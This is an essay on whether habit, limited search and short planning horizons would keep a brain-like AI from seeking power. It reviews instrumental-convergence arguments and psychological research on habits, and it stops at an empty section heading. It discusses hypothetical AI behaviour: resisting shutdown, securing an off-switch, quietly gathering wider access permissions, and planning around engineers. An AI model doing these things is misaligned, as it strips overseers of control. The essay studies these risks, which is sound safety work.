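# Habits, limited search and short horizons as limits on power-seeking in brain-like AI

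## The question and the ideas behind it

Brain-like AI is a possible future kind of artificial intelligence that would learn and plan using the main algorithms of the human brain. People who study its safety worry that it would seek power, which here means acting to gain or keep resources, influence, options or continued operation. These help with almost any task, so a capable planner might pursue them whatever its owners wanted it to do. But people act largely from habit, consider few options before choosing and look only a short way ahead. Some argue that a brain-like AI would share these limits and therefore rarely think of a plan for gaining power, let alone carry one out. Others reply that the limits would fade as the AI grew more capable.

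Suppose a company puts a brain-like AI in charge of a factory and tells it to keep the line moving. The system orders parts, schedules repairs and reroutes work when a machine fails. The plant manager has a switch that turns it off. If there is a 1 in 200 chance each week that she uses it, because of an audit, a fault or a cheaper supplier, the system has about a 23 per cent chance of being shut down within a year. It can't keep the line moving once it is off, so by the standard its owners set, it would do better if nobody could switch it off. Whether it would ever think of that, and whether it would then act, depends on how it chooses what to do.

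### How a brain-like AI would choose

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward which actions to take. At any moment the factory program is in some state. For example, conveyor 3 has jammed and two technicians are on shift. The program takes an action, such as calling one of them over. The world then moves to a new state, and code called the reward function returns a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. The program learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. This is harder than collecting the most reward right now, because stopping the line for maintenance reduces output today but protects it next month.

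To cope with this the program keeps a value function, a learned estimate of all the reward it can expect from a given state onwards. The component that holds the estimate goes by the name of the critic, and the component that proposes actions is the actor. In the textbook version the critic corrects itself after every step:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the old state, s′ is the next state and r is the reward received in between. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of value one step later, and α sets how fast the critic learns. Suppose the critic values the jammed conveyor at 40 and a running one at 70, calling a technician gives a reward of −2, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The step yields −2 + 0.9 × 70 = 61, which is 21 more than the critic's estimate, so the value of the jam rises by a tenth of that, to 42.1. The same difference makes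 the actor slightly more likely to call a technician next time.

That 42.1 is a cached value, which the program can reuse without recomputing it. Habitual (model-free) control relies on cached values. The agent takes the action that past reward has strengthened in this situation, without predicting the outcome. In goal-directed (model-based) control, the agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it called the technician, sent parts round the jam or waited. It then takes the action whose predicted results it values most.

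Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, combines these parts in the way he thinks the brain does. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) defines "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a machine that can do what people can do, such as invent language and science from scratch or carry through a big project, by using the same algorithmic tricks as the brain. It need not have human drives or be a neuron-by-neuron copy of somebody's brain. He classes it as an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learner, which has an actor, a critic and a learned world model to plan with, but the exact version is "yet-to-be-invented". For safety purposes, he thinks it would be more like MuZero than a chatbot, though not exactly like either. MuZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go by learning its own model of the game and searching ahead in it.

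Much then depends on the reward function. In the new version of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes places the human reward function around the hypothalamus and brainstem, where pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. He argues that all human desires come from it directly or indirectly, including those for compassion and justice. Programmers could write any reward function they liked into a brain-like AI's source code. In the factory, they might reward throughput. Byrnes does not expect kindness to emerge by default. For comparison, the game-playing AI MuZero would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. He expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could take more or less time.

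Today's large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn in pretraining to predict the next fragment of an enormous mass of mostly human text, and afterwards they output what they predict. Learning to predict what people write therefore directly makes a model write as they do. Byrnes thinks nothing in the brain works this way. For example, someone who sees a skateboarder learns that skateboarding is possible, but takes it up only if something makes it attractive.

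Byrnes credits imitation with 99 per cent of the competent behaviour of current language models, but the figure is loose. He supports it with what he calls a somewhat made-up example, in which the chance of a correct answer to a hard proof question is 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained model, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after several rounds of reinforcement learning. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement, though that share depends on a guessed starting point. Imitation's share may also be shrinking. A commenter on Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) objected that developers now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, so older evidence about imitation may not stay relevant for long. Byrnes had already allowed that his rule of thumb might one day fail. As of July 2026, in *RL & search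 is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, he still held that language models do not primarily choose actions by reinforcement learning and search.

A language model can produce a scheme for keeping control of a factory because people have written such schemes down. A brain-like AI could read the same schemes, but on Byrnes's account it would learn them as facts about the world and adopt one only if it saw a use for it.

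### Why power helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the worry about the off-switch its classic form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which describes a chess-playing robot. He argues that unless its makers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. None of this requires malice. The robot would resist being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", which he defines as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expects advanced systems of any design to study and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and guard them against change, approximate the rational agent of economics, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

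Omohundro (2016) later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, which says roughly that if you want to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies to making copies of yourself, improving your algorithms and resisting a change of goal. The advice is good, but nothing in it guarantees that the player will work it out. Omohundro's definition of intelligence fills that gap. In the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal", whether neural nets or theorem provers choose them. A system that acts from habit and overlooks its best move does not meet that definition.

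The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the drives into a thesis about reasons. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, there are several things whose attainment would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. He discusses five such means, which look like this in the factory:

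- Self-preservation. A system that is still running next year can still keep the line moving next year, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are. If an engineer changes the goal from output to saving electricity, the later system will let output fall.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information make for better schedules.
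- Technological perfection, or finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into what one values.
- Resource acquisition. Spare parts, money, electricity and computing time all help.

A course of action that gains one of these is a convergent strategy, and getting control of the switch is an obvious example.

Bostrom qualifies several items on his list. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of more intelligence, and he cites the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock. An agent that can't get resources easily may reasonably not pursue them. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, a condition Byrnes emphasizes. Byrnes thinks convergence comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks, months or further ahead, because the benefits of gaining options take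 time to outweigh the effort. A system that cared only about clearing the current jam would gain nothing from disabling the switch, but one instructed to keep the factory running could, because that instruction has no end date.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis joins with the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad labels Goal Realization, is that several things would increase the chance of an agent's final goal being realised, across many goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The 23 per cent risk of a shutdown is enough to make the switch a case of Goal Realization, while Goal Pursuit concerns whether the factory system does anything about it. Thorstad points out that many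 later writers state the thesis as Goal Realization, and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

He doubts that step because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which agents would pursue money and other widely useful things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A factory AI that quietly keeps a spare access code is seeking power, but on a far smaller scale. He argues that the leading arguments, including a family of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, do not establish the stronger claim.

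Habits, limited search and short horizons bear on the same step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, but at an earlier point. In Thorstad's example, he considers robbing the bank and decides against it. An agent that searches only a few options may never consider the robbery, so these limits could matter even if it has no scruples. Thorstad also mentions, but sets aside, a related doubt about whether artificial agents are well described as optimising goals. For a brain-like AI, these limits would provide specific grounds for that doubt.

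### The protective argument and the counter-case

The hopeful view of these limits, the protective argument, runs in four steps.

1. An agent pursues a convergent strategy only if it already holds that strategy as a habit or finds it by planning.
2. The habits of a brain-like AI do not contain such strategies.
3. Its planning is too shallow, too selective and too short-sighted to find them.
4. So a brain-like AI will rarely pursue convergent strategies.

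The argument grants Goal Realization in full. It does not assume that the AI is kind or that its programmers chose the reward function well.

In step 1, every action comes from either habitual or goal-directed control. Trial and error counts as a way of acquiring habits. If the factory system locked the manager out by accident and reward followed, that behaviour would be strengthened and become a habit. Step 2 depends on this not having happened. Reward strengthens what an agent has done, so a system that has never touched its off-switch has no stored value for disabling it. How much protection this gives depends partly on how much behaviour habit governs, which psychologists have tried to measure.

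Step 3 combines several obstacles. To secure the switch, the system would have to learn who holds the access codes, get one, change the settings and keep the manager from noticing, and none of these moves is rewarding by itself. A planner that looks two moves ahead stops before the payoff. Bounded search, which examines only some of the possible action sequences, may also miss the plan because it prunes branches, dropping them before working out their consequences. A branch that starts with a laborious hour of reading access logs is a natural one to drop. The system may also never think of touching the switch. Finally, its horizon, meaning how far into the future outcomes still affect a choice, may be too short, because the benefit arrives only when the manager reaches for the switch, which may be a year away. Any one of these obstacles is enough to prevent the plan, so a defender of step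 3 does not need all of them to hold every time.

The counter-case also has four steps.

1. Each limit is a matter of amount: how much behaviour runs on habit, how many options the agent examines, how many moves deep it looks and how far ahead outcomes still count.
2. Growing capability shifts those amounts in the direction of more planning, wider and deeper search and longer horizons.
3. Convergent strategies lie within reach of some finite amount of search and foresight.
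4. So a brain-like AI that becomes capable enough will find them, and the protection weakens as capability grows.

The question goes back to the founding texts on AI power-seeking. Bostrom writes that, other things being equal, more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the instrumental values they face, so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. Omohundro argues that a system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove its own irrationalities, if doing so did not take too many resources. Byrnes goes further and argues that the highest levels of capability require consequentialist agents, which select actions for their expected effects on the future.

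Engineers who work with reinforcement learning today train an agent, watch what it does, and if they dislike the result, turn it off, adjust something and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working for quite a while. Eventually, though, he thinks someone will train an agent good enough at real-world planning to foresee being turned off. The agent will then plan around the engineers as it would around any other obstacle. He compares it to a person who packs a lunch because they suspect the cafeteria will be closed.

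The counter-case is against step 3 of the protective argument, and against step 2 only to the extent that planning takes over from habit. It does not answer Thorstad's bank example, because an agent that finds the plan for the switch may still reject it if the plan would damage something the agent values. Both sides can agree that a deep enough search would find the plan. They disagree about how deep that search must be, and about whether a system that plans less deeply than that could still run a factory for years.

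## Habits: how they form and how much behaviour they govern

Step 2 of the protective argument is that the habits of a brain-like AI contain no convergent strategies. That would protect people only if habits control most of the system's behaviour, and still control it in important situations. Psychologists have studied both points for decades, first in rats and later, with much more difficulty, in people.

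An action can look the same whether or not it is a habit. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because pressing has been rewarded so often in that box that the sight of the lever triggers the movement by itself. Drummond and Niv (2024) trace these explanations to the psychologists Edward Tolman and Edward Thorndike, respectively. On Tolman's account, the rat learns which outcome its action brings. On Thorndike's, reward strengthens a link between the situation and the response, and the rat learns nothing about the outcome. If the rat stops wanting the food, it should press less on Tolman's account but keep pressing on Thorndike's.

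### Spoiling the food

Two other psychologists, Adams and Dickinson, turned that disagreement into an experiment, the outcome-devaluation test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing to the rats in their home cage, where there is no lever. They either let the rats eat until they want no more or pair the pellets with lithium chloride, which makes the rats feel sick. Finally, they put the rats back in the box with the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, and count the presses.

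The test must be run without food, because a rat that pressed, got a pellet and felt disgusted could learn from that alone that pressing is bad. With no pellets, the rat can only work out that pressing is pointless by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. If it presses less than a rat whose food is still good, it has combined them, and its pressing is goal-directed. If it presses just as much, its pressing is a habit.

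The result depends on how long the rats have trained, because repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which Adams gave some rats moderate training and others extensive training before making them ill with the food. The moderately trained rats then refrained from pressing for it, but the extensively trained rats kept pressing.

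Habit formation depends on the structure of the task as well as on repetition. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, note that habits form most readily when there is a single action with a single outcome and rewards follow an interval schedule, in which a lever press produces food only after some time has passed. Pressing faster on such a schedule brings little extra food, so the rat gets little evidence that its effort matters. They also describe a test in which food becomes equally available whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat slows down, since pressing no longer gains it anything.

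This definition has a gap. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control* that researchers call an action a habit when they fail to find a difference between rats with spoiled food and rats with good food. A confused or forgetful rat would produce the same result. The best evidence against that explanation comes from brain lesions. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats with lesions to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay goal-directed even after extended training, while lesions to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum bring on habits early. If extended training merely confused rats, a brain lesion would be unlikely to prevent the confusion.

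Habitual behaviour also drops quickly once it produces a bad outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli report that when lever presses delivered the spoiled food, overtrained rats reduced their pressing about as fast as modestly trained ones. Rats with damage to the goal-directed circuit are more likely to keep pressing. So the planning system seems to remain available to stop a habit when something goes wrong.

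### The arithmetic of a habit

The standard model of a habit needs one line of mathematics:

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

This is the rule that updated the value of the jammed conveyor, but without the term for the next state, because the pellet ends the episode. Q is the cached value of pressing the lever. Suppose a pellet is worth 10, α is 0.1 and Q starts at 0. The first press raises Q to 1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 9, which makes 1.9. Q is 4.1 after five presses and 8.8 after twenty. After n presses it is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so it approaches 10 in ever smaller steps.

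The experimenter now spoils the food. A planner predicts that a press will bring a pellet, and because the pellet is now worth 0, it values the press at 0. The cached value is still 8.8, because only another press can change it and the rat has not been near the lever. If habit is in control, the rat's first press in the test is based on this old value. That press brings no pellet, so the cached value drops to 7.9. It takes about seven unrewarded presses to fall by half.

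Gershman and colleagues compare the store of cached values to a look-up table, which takes almost no computation to consult but goes out of date. Suppose the factory system has sent parts to line 2 hundreds of times with good results, and overnight the only customer for line 2 cancels. A system that plans can read the cancellation and stop, but one that acts on cached values still sends the first batch.

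The formula does not explain the effect of overtraining, though. A rat that has pressed only five times has a cached value of 4.1, which also does not reflect the sickness, yet moderately trained rats refrain from pressing. Something must determine which of the two numbers the rat acts on.

### How control passes from planning to habit

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the brain compares how uncertain its planning and habit systems are about the value of an action, and follows the more certain one. The two systems tend to be uncertain at different times. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because an animal can learn from a single pellet what pressing a lever does and apply that knowledge whenever its needs change. But working through a long chain of consequences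 takes effort, and errors accumulate along the way. The habit system relies on stored values, which are poor at first because they are based on few rewards, but improve with practice.

This example uses invented numbers to show how control passes from planning to habit. Suppose the planner's estimate of a press's value is always off by about 2, because planning is imprecise, and treat the size of the error as a measure of uncertainty. After five presses the cached value is off by 5.9, so planning controls the rat's behaviour. At the sixteenth press the cached value's error falls below 2 and habit takes over. After twenty presses the error is 1.2. If the experimenter spoils the food after five presses, the rat stops pressing. If she spoils it after twenty, the rat keeps pressing, because the cached value's reliability is still judged by its small errors from before the food was spoiled.

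Other researchers propose that an arbiter in the brain chooses between habit and planning by weighing costs against benefits. In the version Kool and colleagues (2017) present in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, the brain plans when the extra reward is worth the mental effort. Balleine and Dezfouli caution that nobody knows whether the brain contains an arbiter of any kind.

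If something like the uncertainty rule holds, it supports the protective argument less than it might seem to. Under the rule, habit controls what the agent has done many times and planning controls everything else. The factory system may have cleared a thousand jams, and its cached values for clearing them are excellent. But it has no stored value for touching the off-switch, so planning would control any decision about that.

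### The two-step task

In 2011 Daw and four colleagues designed a task that could reveal both kinds of control in one person's choices. Dezfouli and Balleine describe the task in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013) and report their own version, in which fifteen people each played 270 rounds.

In each round, the player presses a left or right key, which brings up one of two slot machines, say a green one or a blue one. The left key leads to the green machine 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the blue one, while the right key does the reverse. These odds never change. The player then presses one of two keys on the machine and may win money. Each of these keys pays out either 70 or 20 per cent of the time, and the payout odds reset from time to time, so the player has to keep checking which machine is good.

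Rounds with an unusual transition reveal whether a player is acting from habit or planning, because the two then lead to opposite choices. Suppose a player presses left, lands on the blue machine against the odds, and wins. A habitual player would press left again, because that key has just led to a reward. A planner would press right, because that key usually leads to the blue machine. If the best key on blue pays out with probability 0.7 and the best on green with 0.2, pressing right gives her a chance of winning of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55, while pressing left gives her 0.35.

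People used both habit and planning. In Dezfouli and Balleine's data, players were more likely to repeat their first key after a win, whichever route had led to it, as habit predicts. The increase was larger when the win came by the usual route, as planning predicts. Daw and his colleagues had also found a mixture of the two.

The habit-like part of behaviour on the two-step task may not be habit. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, point out that the task's payoffs keep changing, which is a poor way to build a habit. They also cite evidence that a player's model-free score on the task does not correlate with other measures of habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports an exploratory result that counts more strongly against equating model-free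 learning with habit, since model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour in a devaluation test. Someone who looks habitual on the two-step task may simply be using a different rule of thumb from the one the experimenters had in mind.

### Routines that a planner picks

Dezfouli and Balleine offer a rival explanation of the same mixture. They think a habit is a sequence of actions that has become a single unit, and that a planner chooses which unit to run. In their example, someone makes a goal-directed decision to eat at the restaurant across the road. This triggers a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out, which she carries out without evaluating each action. Once across, she returns to goal-directed control and chooses from the menu.

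On this account, a player who wins at the slot machines by pressing left and then right learns that the sequence pays, and she repeats it. Her first press looks exactly like a habit based on cached values, but her second can differ. Suppose she presses left again and a different machine comes up. If she is repeating the sequence, she will tend to press right anyway, even though the right key on this machine has its own odds. If she chooses each press separately using cached values, her win on the earlier machine gives her no reason to press right on this one.

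Players tended to repeat the second key specifically when they had won the previous round and repeated the first key, and this combined effect was statistically significant. Dezfouli and Balleine also found support in reaction times, and models in which a planner selects sequences fitted the choices better than models in which the two systems compete at every step. The evidence is only suggestive because there were fifteen players, and Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that it does not rule out every account based on cached values.

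The disagreement matters for brain-like AI because it affects how much habits would limit planning. If the two systems compete, a system that ran 95 per cent on habit would be planning only 5 per cent of the time. If a planner selects the routines, the same system could be pursuing a goal even while it acts on habit. The factory system might log in, check the queue and order parts without evaluating any individual step, and still have chosen that routine because it expects the order to keep the line moving. Measuring how much it does by habit would then reveal very little about how far ahead it plans.

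Habits can also prompt planning. Kool and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work, which helps them plan the best route home.

### Trying to produce habits in people

If overtraining produces habits in rats, it should do so in people too, but for some years only one experiment showed that it did. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two kinds of snack, training one group for one day and another for three. Each person then ate their fill of one snack and went back to the keys. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

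De Wit and colleagues then tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to get a similar effect, and failed every time. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's task. In another, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to prevent mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had six practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come on that side. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. Students with 99 trials were no more likely to do so than students with six.

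These failures are informative because de Wit and colleagues recruited at least 24 people per group, enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Tricomi's. Still, 99 trials in one sitting is not much practice compared with an everyday habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success inducing habits with a game on people's own phones, where longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. However, the keenest players, who had trained more and collected more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

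The other standard test for habit changes the link between the action and the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't pick up habits in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that the opposite error can occur when an experimenter fails to spoil the reward properly, because people will go on working for a reward they still want and the experimenter will mistake this for habit.

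In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) found a way to see habits that people normally suppress. Participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised only until they knew the pairs, which took about 40 trials on average. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and everyone learned the new arrangement. In the test, participants had to respond at a set moment, which let the experimenters control their preparation time.

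With very little time to respond, people guessed. With slightly more time, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key, which they knew to be wrong, and did so more than the group with little practice. These errors were most common when people had between about 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare. Given more than 600 milliseconds, the two groups performed alike. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that the brain prepares the habitual response automatically and replaces it with the goal-directed one if there is time.

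This may explain why de Wit and colleagues found no evidence of habits, since their participants could have had habits and overridden them. It would also fit the researchers' suggestion that compulsive patients' poor results on devaluation tests may come from weaker planning rather than stronger habits. However, Hardwick's method does not reveal habits in every test. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compares the swapped-keys test with a devaluation test, both under time pressure, and finds that whether habits show depends heavily on which test is used. The swapped-keys test requires people to choose a different action, while the devaluation test requires them to hold an action back, and these may be different skills.

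Frölich and colleagues found a milder influence of habit when people had to choose between two keys within 600 milliseconds. Their 100 participants had unknowingly practised a repeating sequence of twelve key presses. On some trials two targets appeared, and participants had to pick the one more likely to bring a reward. They mostly chose sensibly, but the practised sequence biased them towards whichever key came next in it. The bias was stronger in people who had learned the sequence better.

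This evidence all concerns very short intervals. Even with 4,000 trials of practice, the habits in Hardwick's experiment stopped controlling responses after about six-tenths of a second. Gaining control of the factory's off-switch would take days, which would give a planner plenty of time to override a habit at every stage. Step 2 requires habits that keep a system from ever starting such a plan, and split-second errors on a keyboard are not evidence of such habits.

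### A week of text messages

We can learn little from laboratory tasks about how much of an ordinary day is habitual. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for seven days what they were doing. For each activity, people rated how much habit had triggered it and how much they were carrying it out by habit, and reported whether they had intended to do it.

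Earlier estimates did not separate starting an action by habit from carrying it out by habit. People start an action by habit when a cue selects it, as when someone walks into the kitchen and puts the kettle on without thinking about tea. They carry out an action by habit when the movements run smoothly by themselves. Someone who decides to drive to the hospital starts the trip deliberately but probably changes gear out of habit.

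Rebar and colleagues classed 65 per cent of the activities as started by habit and 88 per cent as carried out by habit, and 76 per cent matched the person's intentions. So at least 23 per cent were carried out by habit but started in some other way. Dezfouli and Balleine's theory predicts this, though the result doesn't prove them right. At least 41 per cent were both started by habit and in line with the person's intentions, and at most 24 per cent were started by habit against or without an intention. People started exercise by habit more often than they did other activities, but carried it out by habit less often.

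It is easy to read too much into the 65 per cent figure. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the same size and schedule, which appears to use the same data. Participants got a text message at a random moment within each of six two-hour windows. They described what they were doing and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had decided to do it "automatically" and "without thinking". The average across 3,755 replies was 4.34, just above the middle of the scale. With so many answers near the middle, the percentage of behaviour counted as habitual must depend a good deal on where the researchers set the cut-off. Critics also question whether people can report on their own automatic behaviour. McLaurin and colleagues reply that people can at least report its symptoms, such as starting something without effort.

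Such a number is also hard to apply to power-seeking because prompts at random moments catch activities in proportion to how long they last. An afternoon at a desk may attract two or three prompts, while the minute in which somebody decides to resign will almost certainly attract none. If the factory system makes 10,000 choices a week and 9,999 of them are routine, a diary study would put habit at 99.99 per cent, even though the remaining choice could be to copy an access code.

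### When habits give way

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, review the evidence on when people act from habit. They start with a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, forgetting that it is closed for building work. He reaches the barrier and goes to another entrance. The familiar walk across campus had triggered his old route, and he began to think about where he was going when the barrier stopped him.

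Changing the surroundings can have the same effect. Wood and colleagues describe a study of students who moved to a new university. Those with strong exercise habits kept them up, whatever their intentions, if they could exercise in the same kind of place as before. If the place changed, only those who firmly intended to exercise carried on. In another study, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there even though they said they didn't like it. When they were given popcorn during music videos in a darkened meeting room, people with the same habit ate less if it was stale, as everyone else did.

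Some psychologists reject this picture and argue that every action serves a goal. In their view, regular cinema-goers eat stale popcorn because popcorn is part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that people who valued the popcorn for that reason would probably have said they liked it more, and the regular cinema-goers did not. They add that a critic can always propose another hidden goal, so no experiment could refute the claim. This complaint is fair, but it also means that no experiment can show that the cinema-goers had no goal.

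People rely more on habit when they are tired. In one study in the review, people mentally tired from using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks kept up their frequent behaviours and dropped occasional ones. This held equally for good and bad habits. Sleepiness had a real but small effect in McLaurin and colleagues' data, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in how habitual people's behaviour was. Stress and time pressure also favour habit. Higher stakes tend to favour planning. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) reports that people prepare goal-directed responses faster when they can earn a reward. In an emergency these influences may conflict, since the stakes are high but there is little time.

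The evidence suggests that habit governs much of people's routine action, often in pursuit of a goal they did not choose by habit. Its influence is weakest when the situation is new or a lot depends on the choice. Taking control of an off-switch would be new to the factory system, would matter a great deal to keeping the line moving, and would leave plenty of time to think. There is therefore little reason to expect habit to hinder the system once it has begun to consider taking control.

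Habit might still keep the idea from occurring to the system. The professor started thinking because the door was shut, but on an ordinary day in the factory the system clears jammed conveyors by routine, and nothing draws its attention to the switch. An email from the plant manager about next month's audit might draw its attention there.

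## Whether a habit can itself be a power-seeking strategy

Step 2 of the protective argument is more plausible for the off-switch, which the factory system has never touched, than for most ways of gaining resources and influence. Most of these are ordinary actions, such as asking for a password or holding back spare parts for its own line. The system could do either many times a week, and reward could strengthen these actions as it strengthens any other.

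Arguments about power-seeking tend to leave out the possibility that a habit could itself be a power-seeking strategy, because they are about agents that plan. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) states his version of instrumental convergence for agents that are intelligent and strategic and that plan in suitable ways. That version would not cover an agent that ran entirely on habit, but such an agent might still end up with a great deal of power.

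### A key and a door

A room contains a key on a table and a locked door that hides a reward of 10. An agent that knows nothing about keys tries things at random, and eventually it happens to pick up the key and open the door. The update rule for cached values then raises the value of opening the door, which settles at 10 after many visits. Taking the key brings no reward, but it leads to a situation worth 10 one step later. With γ = 0.9, the cached value of taking the key settles at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the key is in a drawer, the value of opening the drawer settles at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

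Value moves backwards one step per visit. With α at 0.1, opening the door is worth 1 after the first success, while taking the key is still worth 0, because holding a key had no value when the agent picked it up. On the second visit, taking the key leads to something worth 1, so its value rises to 0.09. The agent ends up taking the key because of what followed on earlier visits, without ever predicting that the key will open the door.

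Suppose an agent learns in fifty rooms with different rewards, and a key helps in all of them. If the agent keeps its values in a look-up table, it has to learn the key's value separately in each room, and what it learned doesn't carry over to a fifty-first room. A neural network estimates values from features that the rooms share, so learning about the key in one room also raises its estimate for keys in others. An agent with such a network may pick up the key in the fifty-first room before it has seen a door. It would then have learned a convergent strategy without planning.

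In the factory, the keys might be access permissions. Some jobs stall because the system can't read a supplier's account or a maintenance log. Each time it asks for wider access and gets it, the job finishes and the system is rewarded. After a few hundred such jobs, it may ask for access whenever anything stalls. Within a year it could have access to most of the plant's computers, including the one that controls the off-switch, even if it never considered the switch.

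Habitual power-seeking has weaknesses that a planner's does not. If someone removes the door, the agent keeps collecting keys for a while because its cached value is out of date. Engineers can also train the habit away. A penalty of 10 for each key taken lowers the value of taking one from 9 to −1, and the agent stops. A planner that wanted what was behind the door might instead look for a way to take the key unseen.

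The agent also has to perform the whole sequence by chance before it can learn it. If it chooses at random among ten actions at each step, it will make two particular moves in a row about once in 100 attempts. Six particular moves would take a million attempts on average, or about 2,700 years at one attempt a day. Rewards along the way greatly shorten the search, so small gains in access are easier to learn by habit than a six-step scheme for the switch.

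Some psychologists doubt that habits involve stored values at all and, like Thorndike, treat them as links between a situation and a response. If they are right, value could not pass back from the door to the key through habit, and the agent would need some other reason to keep taking keys until doing so became a habit. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments to distinguish stored values from the planner-chosen sequences that Dezfouli and Balleine propose, and found that people use both. The dispute matters less for a brain-like AI, because an engineer who gives it a critic is building in stored values.

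### Money

Money is the most familiar example of this. A banknote means nothing to a baby, but people learn to work for money because of what it has brought them. This learning doesn't require language, since psychologists have trained chimpanzees to work for tokens that they could exchange for food. A chimpanzee's token buys the few things the experimenter offers, while money buys most of what people want, so nearly every purchase reinforces the value people place on it.

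Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested how small payments affect people's behaviour after the payments stop. Their 86 participants watched fields of moving coloured shapes. A symbol in the middle of the screen showed whether to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of movement, and they answered with one of two keys. For each person, a correct answer under one of these three rules had an 85 per cent chance of earning a reward, against 15 per cent under the other two. Each reward was worth 50 cents, though only one of the six blocks of trials, picked at random, counted for real money. Nobody told the participants which rule paid more.

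After a six-minute break, the participants did two more blocks, knowing that they could no longer earn anything. They were still more accurate under the rule that had paid well, by roughly two or three percentage points, and about 1.7 per cent faster. All three rules used the same two keys, so the money must have strengthened the tendency to follow the rule, not a particular key press.

The effect is small, and it concerns how well people do something that used to be rewarded. Whether people accumulate money by habit is a separate question, and planning clearly plays a large part in that. If the government announced that a banknote would be worthless from Monday, most people would refuse it on Monday without first having to find that it buys nothing. An agent that relied only on cached values would refuse it only after trying to spend it and failing.

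### When stored values look like strategy

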